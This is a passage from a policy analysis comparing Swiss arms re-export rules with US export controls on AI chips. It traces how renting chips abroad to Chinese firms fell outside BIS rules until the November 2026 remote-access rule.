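The Swiss refusal followed from a neutrality rule in the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state may let private companies sell arms to countries at war, but any restriction it imposes must apply equally to both sides. Lifting the ban for Ukraine while keeping it for Russia would therefore have been difficult to reconcile with the conventions. Pascal Lottaz, who studies neutrality at Kyoto University, told Swissinfo that an exception would have obliged Switzerland to send Russia an equal quantity of arms, which the government wanted to avoid. His claim goes further than the conventions, which require equal restrictions but not equal deliveries.

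Without some control over re-exports, the ban on direct sales would also be easy to avoid, because a government could order ammunition from Switzerland and send it straight to a war zone. The charity terre des hommes schweiz's *Center-right wants arms exports to unjust regimes and terrorist groups* warns that the reform could let Swiss weapons reach wars through third countries.

Germany had accepted the condition when it bought the ammunition. If Switzerland had waived it because the buyer was friendly and the cause was good, other buyers could reasonably have expected the same in the next war. The weak point in the Swiss position is that the ammunition had belonged to Germany for decades and would have protected Ukrainian cities from air attack. A rule that kept Swiss companies from profiting from the war also blocked a gift that would have earned them nothing.

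### The vote of November 2026

Swiss politicians had tightened the law shortly before the invasion. In March 2021 the government asked for the power to depart from the export criteria in exceptional cases, but parliament refused, under pressure from a popular initiative against arms exports to countries in civil war. In December 2023 parliament told the government to bring the proposal back, according to a document from the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet. On 19 December 2025 parliament passed an amendment that went further than the government had asked. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum.

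Swiss voters approved the change on 29 November 2026, with 54.3 per cent in favour. Under the new text, the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), the Federal Council no longer asks foreign governments for a non-re-export declaration by default. It may still ask for one, but only if reasons of foreign policy, neutrality or security require it. Switzerland will in principle not ask for one for parts and assemblies that go into an international supply chain.

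The amendment also creates a list of favoured countries. Switzerland will approve exports to them even when they are involved in a war, unless there are exceptional circumstances and Swiss interests require a refusal. The list had 25 countries when parliament voted. In May 2026 the government decided to add the remaining members of the European Union and the European Free Trade Association (Swiss Federal Council, *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states*, 2026). The list now has 36 countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not Ukraine.

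For other countries, the Federal Council can now depart from the usual criteria in exceptional circumstances. If it does so for a single decision, it must inform parliament's security committees within 24 hours. If it issues a general ordinance, the exception can last at most four years and can be extended once. The extended ordinance lapses after six months unless the Federal Council has sent parliament a proposal to change the law.

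Swiss President Guy Parmelin said the vote would give the government room for manoeuvre and show partners that Switzerland was reliable, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). He also promised that officials would still examine every export separately. The industry association Swissmem, by contrast, emphasises that buyers will generally be free to pass Swiss arms on.

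It is not yet clear how much freedom buyers will have in practice. The Federal Council has to decide when the amendment takes effect, and the government plans to settle the details in the first half of 2027, according to Tachles' *«Neutrale» Schweize lockerte Waffenexporte* (2026). Direct exports to Ukraine will remain illegal, and the government must stop an export if it has indications that the buyer will send the goods there. The reform is not retroactive, so Germany is still bound by the promise it signed when it bought its old Gepard rounds. Before the referendum, the German ambassador, Markus Potzel, said there was still "no guarantee" that Germany could freely dispose of the Swiss weapons it buys in future.

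## Chip re-export rules and why renting fell outside them

Unlike Switzerland, which controls the Gepard rounds through a promise Germany signed, BIS controls an AI chip through regulations that apply to the chip itself. BIS's control therefore depends heavily on how those regulations define their terms.

### Which chips the EAR cover

Besides American goods, which the EAR cover wherever they go, foreign-made goods can become subject to the regulations in two ways.

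Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. For a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 per cent. Content counts as controlled if it would need a licence to go to the same destination by itself. If a Malaysian company builds a $400,000 machine with $80,000 of controlled American parts, the American share is 20 per cent. The EAR would generally not apply if the company sold the machine to China, but would apply if it sold the machine to Iran. BIS sets the limit at zero for some sensitive products.

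This rule counts only American content, and Nvidia designs its chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan. Chips like these are covered by the foreign direct product rule, which applies to a foreign-made item that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every factory that can make advanced chips has such equipment. The version for advanced computing applies regardless of the chip's destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026.

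BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP, a measure it introduced in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes results at different lengths roughly comparable. BIS uses the highest result.

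Nvidia's H200 can do about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks can do about 1,250 trillion, for a TPP of 40,000. The main threshold for control is 4,800, though lower ones apply to smaller chips with high performance for their size. When BIS relaxed its review policy for China in January 2026, it offered case-by-case review only to chips with a TPP below 21,000, so the H200 can qualify but the Blackwell chips cannot.

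### Which transactions need a licence

An export or re-export requires an item to cross a border, but an in-country transfer does not. The regulation *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines such a transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within a single foreign country.

Whether one of these transactions needs a licence depends on the chip's destination and recipient. Country Group D:5 is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China and names Macau separately. An advanced chip needs a licence to go to any of these places, or to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of them. BIS restates this requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule it issued in November.

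Before that rule, a seller would have needed a licence to supply a rack of Blackwell chips to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Jakarta. An Indonesian company could have bought the same rack without the seller needing a licence, put it in the same building and let the Shanghai company use it all day.

That result is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began them, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve its calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens. A weapons designer can do those calculations on a rented chip, but BIS had written its rules about who received the hardware.

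### The opinion of January 2009

In October 2008, BIS received a letter asking whether the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, then fairly new businesses in which customers supplied data and the provider's machines processed it. BIS answered in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The EAR control items, and computing capacity is not an item. A provider that sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the system, would be exporting those things, but according to the letter, customers mostly needed open-source software and no special expertise.

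BIS then considered who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them. Under the EAR, an exporter is someone in the United States with the authority to decide that an item will leave the country. BIS reasoned that the customer, not the provider, gets the main benefit from sending the results abroad, so the provider is not the exporter unless it is acting as the customer's agent. But a foreign customer is outside the United States, so it cannot be the exporter either. If the customer had used an American cloud to produce controlled technology, nobody would have been the exporter under the opinion.

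Because the service was outside the EAR, BIS also told providers that they did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

The opinion did set one limit, based on a separate rule on the activities of "US persons", which covers American companies and citizens. A provider could not knowingly give direct help with missile work in certain countries or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the help would serve such work. But according to the letter, providers could not see what their customers were running, so they would seldom have had that knowledge.

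BIS had already restricted remote use in another part of the EAR. Under the APP licence exception, companies could export certain computers without a licence provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not access them, "either physically or computationally". The 2009 opinion exempted clouds from this condition where the software spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which machine had served which customer. BIS called the condition "impractical" in that setting. That reasoning would not cover an operator that reserves whole racks for one customer, because the operator knows which machines that customer is using.

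### Foreign administrators and online software

Two later opinions extended the same approach. In January 2011, BIS considered cloud companies whose foreign employees might see controlled technology that customers had stored. Showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States normally counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS concluded that the cloud company was not an exporter and so could not be making a deemed export. In Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), the lawyer Clif Burns objected that a person who gives a foreigner access is a deemed exporter even if he is not an ordinary one.

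In the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found that software is not exported when foreigners use it on an American server without downloading it. They send data to the server and get processed data back, but the software stays where it is. This held even for encryption software that would have needed a licence to be sent to certain foreign governments. If the software was on a server abroad, a government's use of it was not a re-export either. DeButts (2014) concluded that the three opinions showed cloud companies how to serve foreign customers without export authorisation.

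Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out that a foreign cloud customer uses a program just as if it were installed on his own hard drive. A customer can also use a rented chip as if it were his own, at least to train a model. But BIS treated receiving information differently from using a chip. A foreign engineer who reads a controlled chip design on a screen has received technology, which is an export, while one who runs programs on the chip for a month has received nothing that the EAR control, unless the provider also sends controlled software or technology.

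The BIS position still has good arguments behind it. The regulations are written in terms of items, and a company needs to know whether it is exporting before it accepts a customer. When the US government wanted to restrict services, it had laws that did so expressly. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned providers that they might need a licence from the Treasury Department, whose sanctions can prohibit services to a country or person even if no goods change hands.

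### Testing a rental against "change in end user"

The advisory opinions all predate the current definition of an in-country transfer. BIS had revised its definition of "transfer" in November 2008, two months before the first opinion, with *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008). An older text, still found in the University of Washington's glossary entry *Transfer*, describes an in-country transfer as a "shipment, transmission, or release of items" from one person to another. If that was the wording in 2009, renting plainly fell outside it, for the same reason that it was not an export.

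Under the 2016 definition, a chip can get a new end user without leaving its rack. Congress used much the same wording in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. This wording raises the question of whether a Chinese customer who rented a chip in Indonesia was its new end user.

In ordinary English, a customer who rents a chip is its end user, but the EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. The customer uses the chip, but the operator receives it. The 2016 definition of an in-country transfer also requires the change of end user to happen "within the same foreign country". If a customer in Shanghai rents a chip in Jakarta, there is no re-export because the chip has not moved, and the change is not clearly in-country because the new user is outside Indonesia.

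A change of end use is easier to argue when, for example, a telephone company buys chips to run its own network and later rents them out. A cloud operator that buys chips to rent them out is following its stated end use, which stays the same when one customer replaces another. The argument works against the cloud operator only if the end use is the customer's own project rather than the rental business. Any new customer could then amount to a transfer, even one who logged in for ten minutes, and the operator would have to check thousands of customers against the licence rules.

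*Get Ready, Here They Come*, a law-firm note on the 2016 changes, explains that the State Department wrote its arms-law definition of "retransfer" to parallel BIS's definition of in-country transfer. The State Department then amended its definition to make clear that it included temporary transfers to third parties, but BIS made no matching change. Such a change might not have settled whether renting chips counted as a transfer, because a cloud operator keeps possession of them throughout.

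BIS neither withdrew the cloud opinions when it adopted the new definition nor said that they no longer applied to large clusters, so the gap that the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* stayed open until November 2026. The text of the 2016 definition left some room to argue against the opinions, but a company that relied on them had the better case. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would add remote access to the statute.

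### 2,304 chips in Jakarta

The Indonesian rental shows how these rules worked in practice. The Wall Street Journal published its investigation on 12 November 2025 (cited in Mayer Brown, *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules*, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, for about $100 million. At a TPP of 40,000 per chip, the racks had a combined TPP of about 92 million.

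Indosat owned the racks and hosted them at its site in Jakarta, where they were in place by October 2025. The user was INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, which develops AI for finance and health. Aivres, a Californian server maker, sold Indosat the racks and had also found INF Tech as the customer. Indosat bought them only after INF Tech had signed a contract.

| Step | What happened | Why the parties could proceed without a licence |
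|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to Aivres | Nvidia sold the chips to a company in California | Nothing left the United States |
| Aivres to Indosat | Aivres sold the racks to a buyer in Jakarta | Indonesia did not yet need a licence, and Indosat was not a blacklisted company |
| Indosat to INF Tech | INF Tech used the chips over a network | Under the 2009 opinion, supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR |

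The Aivres sale is a little less straightforward than the table suggests. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Inspur, a Chinese company, owned a third of Aivres's parent. In 2023 the United States had put Inspur on its Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, over alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers. But Aivres was an American company, and Inspur's stake did not put it on the list.

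Indosat's own ownership is a less clear-cut case. Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong jointly own the company, according to ZeroHedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, a summary of the Journal's story. If CK Hutchison had been Indosat's ultimate parent, the sale would have needed a licence regardless of who rented the chips. A Qatari parent would not have triggered that requirement, because Qatar is not in Country Group D:5. The lawyers who told the Journal that the arrangement was legal must have assumed that CK Hutchison was not the ultimate parent. The EAR refer to a single ultimate parent, which makes the test awkward to apply to a joint venture.

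Two of the three accounts place the servers in Indonesia, while PC Gamer writes that they reached "Chinese shores". Indonesia is much more plausible, because sending the servers to China would have been a re-export that needed a licence, and the lawyers are very unlikely to have approved it.

The chips' end use did not change after they arrived, either. Indosat had lined up INF Tech, a Chinese customer, before it bought them. An in-country transfer rule applies only when there is a change, so it did not cover this arrangement. BIS would have needed a rule that applied to the original sale and took into account whom the data center would serve.

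According to ZeroHedge, the lawyers' one condition was that INF Tech must not be using the chips directly to help China with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. INF Tech told the Journal that it did no research with military applications, and none of the accounts reports any military use. The rule on US persons did not bind Indosat, which is not a US person, but it did apply to Aivres. It also covers American citizens abroad, including INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan.

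The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, might have changed the outcome. It extended licence requirements for advanced chips to most of the world, including Indonesia, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Tom's Hardware, the rule would have prevented the Indonesian deal. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration under Biden, told the Journal more cautiously that it would have given the government a chance to scrutinise the customers. Officials might still have approved a sale to a telephone company whose client was a finance and health start-up.

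BIS has since disputed the legal status of some earlier rentals to Chinese companies, in statements that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

### The proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The proposal would have let the department restrict or ban accounts held by particular people, or by customers in particular countries.

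The proposal relied on emergency economic powers instead of the EAR, so the department could regulate renting directly without having to show that it was an export. But the duties applied only to American providers and companies reselling their services. Indosat was an Indonesian company renting out its own machines, so it would not have had to identify INF Tech to anyone.

The Commerce Department appears never to have issued a final rule. The reporting duty for AI training came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The duty to identify customers came from a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so the department could still have gone ahead with that part.

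### The guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and published guidance on training AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The guidance explained how existing rules on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could apply when a data center trained models for such a company. It did not create a new licence requirement.

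A seller might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign data center if it knew that the operator would use them to train a model for one of those purposes. An operator that already had chips might need a licence before using them for such training, because the change of use could be an in-country transfer. US persons might need a licence before supporting the training in any way.

In its point about operators, BIS applied the 2016 definition to chips that stayed in their racks. It accepted that the end use of a data center's chips could include what a customer was doing with them, at least when the customer was building weapons or working for military intelligence. This departed considerably from the 2009 opinion, which was based only on what the provider sent to the customer.

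The guidance affected few rentals because it applied only if someone in the chain knew about the prohibited purpose. A customer with such a purpose would be unlikely to mention it, and an operator that does not monitor its customers' work would struggle to discover it. A company can also train a general model for ordinary business and give a copy to the army a year later. The guidance did not cover INF Tech's stated work in finance and health, and the Indonesian deal went ahead within months of the guidance being published.

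BIS went further in November 2026 with Section 744.24 of the EAR, which requires a licence when a data center will give D:5 or Macau customers large-scale access to advanced chips, even if nobody knows of any military purpose.

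## Remote-access conditions written into chip licences

Two years before Section 744.24, BIS began limiting rentals without treating them as exports. A seller needs BIS's approval to deliver advanced chips to many countries, and BIS can require, as a condition of approval, that the buyer not rent the chips to certain customers. The 2009 opinion does not prevent this, because the condition is part of the sale of the hardware.

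Remote-access conditions work only where the sale needs a licence. Aivres could sell its racks to Indosat without one, so BIS had no licence review in which to ask who would rent them.

### Pre-approved data centers

For years BIS had run a validated end-user programme, which lets exporters ship to approved foreign companies without a licence for each order. Its members included the Samsung and SK Hynix memory-chip factories in China. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a rule BIS published in the Federal Register in October 2024, extended the programme to data centres. Operators could apply for data centres in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, except D:5 countries.

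An operator that applied had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it. It also had to estimate how much computing power each kind of use would need, describe how it would manage customers' logins, and explain how it would keep Chinese equipment out of the building. BIS would also consider whether the operator's government had given the United States assurances about safe use. Officials from four departments would then assess, among other things, whether the operator could prevent the "misuse and diversion of computing resources", although BIS had treated computing capacity as outside its rules in 2009.

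Approval would come in a letter, with conditions written for the particular operator. BIS said, for example, that an operator might have to admit American inspectors and deny access to anyone working for a company on the Entity List. The example most relevant to rental is "Not provide computing power above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern". The rule did not set the thresholds, so BIS could give two operators different limits.

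Every six months the operator had to send BIS a report with four parts:

- an inventory of the chips and other items it had received
- the dates they arrived and who received them
- a description of how it was using its computing power
- a list of current customers, with a description of what each was using

A company that did not monitor what its customers ran would have struggled to provide the last two. BIS asked for this information only "as appropriate", so it could have accepted fairly general answers. Even so, BIS would have learned more about each site from the reports than the Energy Department knew about American plutonium in Europe.

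### The buyer's certificate in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world but exempted most buyers in the United States and 18 allied or partner countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. To use the exemption, the seller needed a certificate from the company that would own the chips. The owner signed it once, and BIS received a copy only if the owner's chips reached 253 million TPP, about 6,300 of the Blackwell chips in Indosat's racks.

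In one clause of the certificate, the owner agreed not to transfer the chips, without BIS's authorisation, to any company located or headquartered outside the listed countries. In another, it agreed not to use them "to provide Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS) access for training AI models" of the most advanced kind for such companies. IaaS means renting out computing power on which customers run their own programs.

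The rental clause was much narrower than the restriction on sales. It applied only to training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a level BIS associated with the next generation of models. A Japanese owner would have needed permission to sell one chip to a company in Shanghai, but could have rented the company thousands of chips for ordinary work without permission.

A rough calculation shows which rentals that would have affected. One of Indosat's Blackwell chips can perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed:

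- INF Tech's 2,304 chips would manage about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and need roughly 500 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.
- A customer using 15,000 similar chips, the size of the Datasection cluster that Tencent partly rented, would need about 77 days.

INF Tech could therefore have rented its cluster for more than a year without coming near the limit, while Tencent could have reached it in a few months if it had used all of Datasection's chips on one model.

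In its guidelines for pre-approved operators, BIS allowed them to rent out chips for running finished models. It said it would forbid such rentals only if it put "equivalent restrictions" on computing in the United States. A separate ban on military and other prohibited uses still applied, but an operator that did not monitor its customers would have had trouble telling a surveillance agency's work from a shop's customer-service program.

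### Caps on quantity and location

Indonesia was not among the listed countries, so Aivres would have needed permission under the AI Diffusion Rule to supply Indosat. The rule exempted orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 670 of these chips, but Indosat's order came to 92 million TPP. Above that limit, BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of approval until the country's total reached 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The Indosat order would have used about 12 per cent of that allowance. BIS would have seen the purchase and could have asked about INF Tech, but it would have begun by favouring approval. This fits Kendler's view, that the rule offered a chance to scrutinise the deal, better than the view that the rule would have prevented it.

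The rule also split the data-center programme into universal and national authorisations. Companies from the listed countries could get a universal authorisation to build in most of the world, but could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the listed countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one unlisted country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Other operators could apply for a national authorisation, with a cap that rose from about 16,000 Blackwell chips per company in early 2025 to about 127,000 in 2027. BIS intended the cap to keep each operator about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

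In return, operators had less to report about their customers. Those with a national authorisation still had to list their customers, but no longer had to describe what those customers were doing. Those with a universal authorisation did not have to send a list, but had to keep usage logs. An applicant for a national authorisation also had to explain how it could verify that its chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a signal takes longer to arrive from farther away. This method can show that a chip has not been smuggled to China, but not who has rented it.

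### Control over the trained model

Limits on who may rent chips do not determine what happens to a model after training, so the AI Diffusion Rule also controlled model weights. BIS gave the weights their own entry on its control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which covered unpublished weights from models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations.

BIS extended this control to models trained abroad by treating the data center as a manufacturing plant. If a "major component" of that plant was an advanced chip subject to the EAR, the model was subject to the EAR too. A company in Jakarta that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to another country, or to another company in Indonesia, unless an exception applied.

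Of all the chip rules, this one came closest to the nuclear consent right over material "produced through the use of" American supplies. Nobody can divide a model into American and foreign shares, and the rule avoided that problem by controlling the whole model. The control still applied if the owner trained the model further on chips outside American jurisdiction.

BIS would presume against granting a licence to companies from outside the listed countries. It reasoned that a thief who obtained the weights once could copy them anywhere, so a single diversion might be permanent. Companies from the listed countries could store weights abroad, except in Macau or D:5 countries, if the site met strict security standards.

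BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted unpublished weights from any model less capable than the best published one, because someone seeking a dangerous model could download the better one. The control would therefore have covered fewer existing models each time a company published a stronger one. BIS placed no new restriction on using a controlled model over a network while its weights stayed with the developer, just as it had controlled possession of chips but not their remote use.

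The rule did change cloud companies' position. Under the 2009 opinion, a foreign customer could download results from an American cloud without anyone counting as the exporter. BIS now warned that a provider helping to train a controlled model for a company from outside the listed countries might be aiding a violation if the weights later went abroad without a licence. The warning applied even if the customer was that company's American subsidiary. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and if so to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

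### A rule that BIS never enforced

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In a May 2025 press release, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department promised to rescind and replace it. The department did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule that took effect that day removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091.

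The text stayed in the regulations for the eighteen months in between. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies as having to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the press release was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department would have had to submit to Congress.

After the announcement, exporters also asked BIS whether the 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent was still in force, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the EAR (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied.

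### G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. In a Middle East Institute policy memo of January 2026, Mohammed Soliman writes that both companies can buy "up to 35,000" Nvidia GB300 chips. That could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 in total.

Even on the lower reading, 35,000 chips, the order is about fifteen times the size of the Indosat purchase. The GB300 is a newer version of Indosat's chips. At the older chips' rating of 40,000 TPP each, the order would total 1.4 billion TPP, well above the 790 million that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country under ordinary licences. The order is still small compared with the two countries' plans. Soliman estimates that a one-gigawatt data center needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill about 7 per cent of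 one.

The Commerce Department made the approval depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish them with the announcement. Soliman called the mandate vague and urged the department to publish the requirements. He wanted clear standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing technology leaks to restricted countries, as well as a defined period between approval and delivery.

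The missing terms matter for rental because Soliman expects American AI developers and cloud companies to serve customers in Asia and Africa from these sites. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether G42 may rent chips to a Chinese company's African subsidiary, or whether it must tell BIS about such a customer. By contrast, approvals of plutonium shipments appear in the Federal Register. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a detailed security plan would help thieves, but publishing limits on which customers may rent the chips would not.

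Section 744.24, a 2026 change, applies worldwide, so it also covers new chips for either company's data centers. Both companies now face a published limit on large-scale rentals to D:5 and Macau customers, in addition to whatever they agreed to in 2025.

### H200-class chips for China

BIS also put rental conditions on chips going to China itself. Besides the TPP limit of 21,000, the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 requires a chip's total memory bandwidth to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a large model. Both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

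This policy covers only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same chip for a subsidiary in Jakarta, BIS would still apply a presumption of denial.

To protect American buyers, the applicant must show that its Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and that the total computing power of the chips it sends to China and Macau will be no more than half that of the same product it has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

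The applicant, usually the chip's maker or seller, must also deal with four points about remote users:

1. It confirms that no military or military-intelligence user, and no party on certain blacklists, "will be granted remote access to the items".
2. It obtains a description of how the buyer will check its customers' identities to keep such users out, and gives this to BIS.
3. It lists every intended rental customer that is in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there.
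4. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant verifies that the buyer and its customers will not pass on "model weights trained on the AI commodities" to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. They must also not give the prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

The fourth condition brought back control over trained models while the AI Diffusion Rule was unenforced. It goes further than the rule in one respect, because it has no minimum of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and so covers even small models. It also has no exemption for published weights, so it is unclear whether a customer may release a model for anyone to download. The condition applies only where the buyer rents out computing power. A company that rents H200s from a Chinese cloud must promise BIS that it will keep its model's weights to itself, while a Chinese company that trains a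 model on its own H200s need not. BIS had for years regulated ownership more strictly than rental, but this condition is stricter on rental.

For rented chips, the conditions address a weakness in the May 2025 guidance, under which a company could train a model for ordinary business and give the army a copy later. But BIS might not learn of a breach. The applicant must rely on the Chinese buyer for much of its information, and a large Chinese cloud company may have thousands of customers, nearly all of whom belong on the list. The rule sets no schedule for updating that list as customers change, and it does not require the buyer to admit American inspectors, as operators in the 2024 programme had to. BIS writes that it will check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but this will be harder in China than in the United Arab Emirates.

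### Withdrawing approval after delivery

These approvals resemble advance consent, so the table compares them with Japan's reprocessing consent.

| Approval | Who makes the promises | How long they last | What the United States can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center programme (2024 terms) | The operator | Until the chips no longer need a licence for that location | Permission for further shipments |
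| AI Diffusion certificate (never enforced) | The owner of the chips | No end date | Access to more chips without a licence |
| G42 and Humain | The two companies | Not published | Not published |
| H200 licences for China | The exporter, relying on the buyer | No period set in the rule | Permission for chips not yet shipped |
| Japan's reprocessing consent | The Japanese government | As long as the main agreement | Consent to further reprocessing, in extreme cases |

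BIS has far more legal freedom to change or withdraw its consent than the United States has with Japan. The 2024 Federal Register text made an operator's status "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation", and BIS did not have to find an exceptional danger or consult the operator's government first. The AI Diffusion Rule would have added a political ground by letting BIS revoke a national authorisation if either government ended their arrangement.

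Revocation has less effect on chips that have already arrived. The 2024 rule gave the United States no right to demand them back, and BIS cannot turn them off remotely. BIS can punish a company that broke its conditions, but an operator that had obeyed them all could keep running its chips after losing its status.

The stronger threat is to refuse the next order. Soliman points out that AI chips stay at peak performance only briefly before a new generation appears, so an operator that wants to stay competitive must soon buy more. A country with a working reprocessing plant can keep separating plutonium for decades without buying another plant. This threat should therefore carry more weight with a data center operator than with Japan, at least until operators can buy comparable chips from China.

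The conditions are also less durable than nuclear ones. The 2024 rule released an operator from the conditions on its chips if BIS stopped requiring a licence to send such chips to its location, or created an exception that covered them. If an operator had promised not to rent 10,000 chips to Chinese military suppliers, and a later administration dropped the licence requirement for the operator's country, the promise would end even for chips already there. Only the general rules still in force would apply. Under the Euratom agreement, the duties on peaceful use and retransfers continue even after the agreement ends.

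## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

BIS can attach conditions only to sales that need a licence, and Aivres needed none to supply Indosat. The rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, added Section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will give companies from China or certain other countries large-scale access to computing power.

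The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, before public comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department cited the Export Control Reform Act as its authority to issue the rule in this form. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote and directed the rule, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to decide the licence applications and tell companies what the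 wording means.

### What triggers the licence requirement

Under Section 744.24, a company needs a licence when all of the following are true:

- It exports or re-exports an item, or transfers it within a foreign country.
- The item is an advanced chip, a server containing such chips, or related software or technology.
- The company has "knowledge" at the time that the item will go into use in a data center that supplies computing power to a D:5 or Macau customer, directly or indirectly.
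- The computing power supplied exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

Section 744.24 depends on where the customer's company is based, and the data center can be anywhere abroad. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as a D:5 or Macau customer because its ultimate parent is in China. Johnson, however, describes the restrictions as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects "robust due diligence", including checks on direct and indirect ownership. A server maker selling to a data center must therefore ask who the data center's customers are. The rule covers indirect supply, so it applies even when a customer gets access through a middleman, as Tencent did with Datasection's chips.

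### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has the same peak speed as the later H200:

TPP of one H100 = 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 757.6

A data center could therefore give a Chinese customer remote access to up to 757 H100s without a licence. For the Blackwell chips in a GB200 rack, at 40,000 TPP each, the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips.

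| Amount of computing power | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | 11,990,880 | No |
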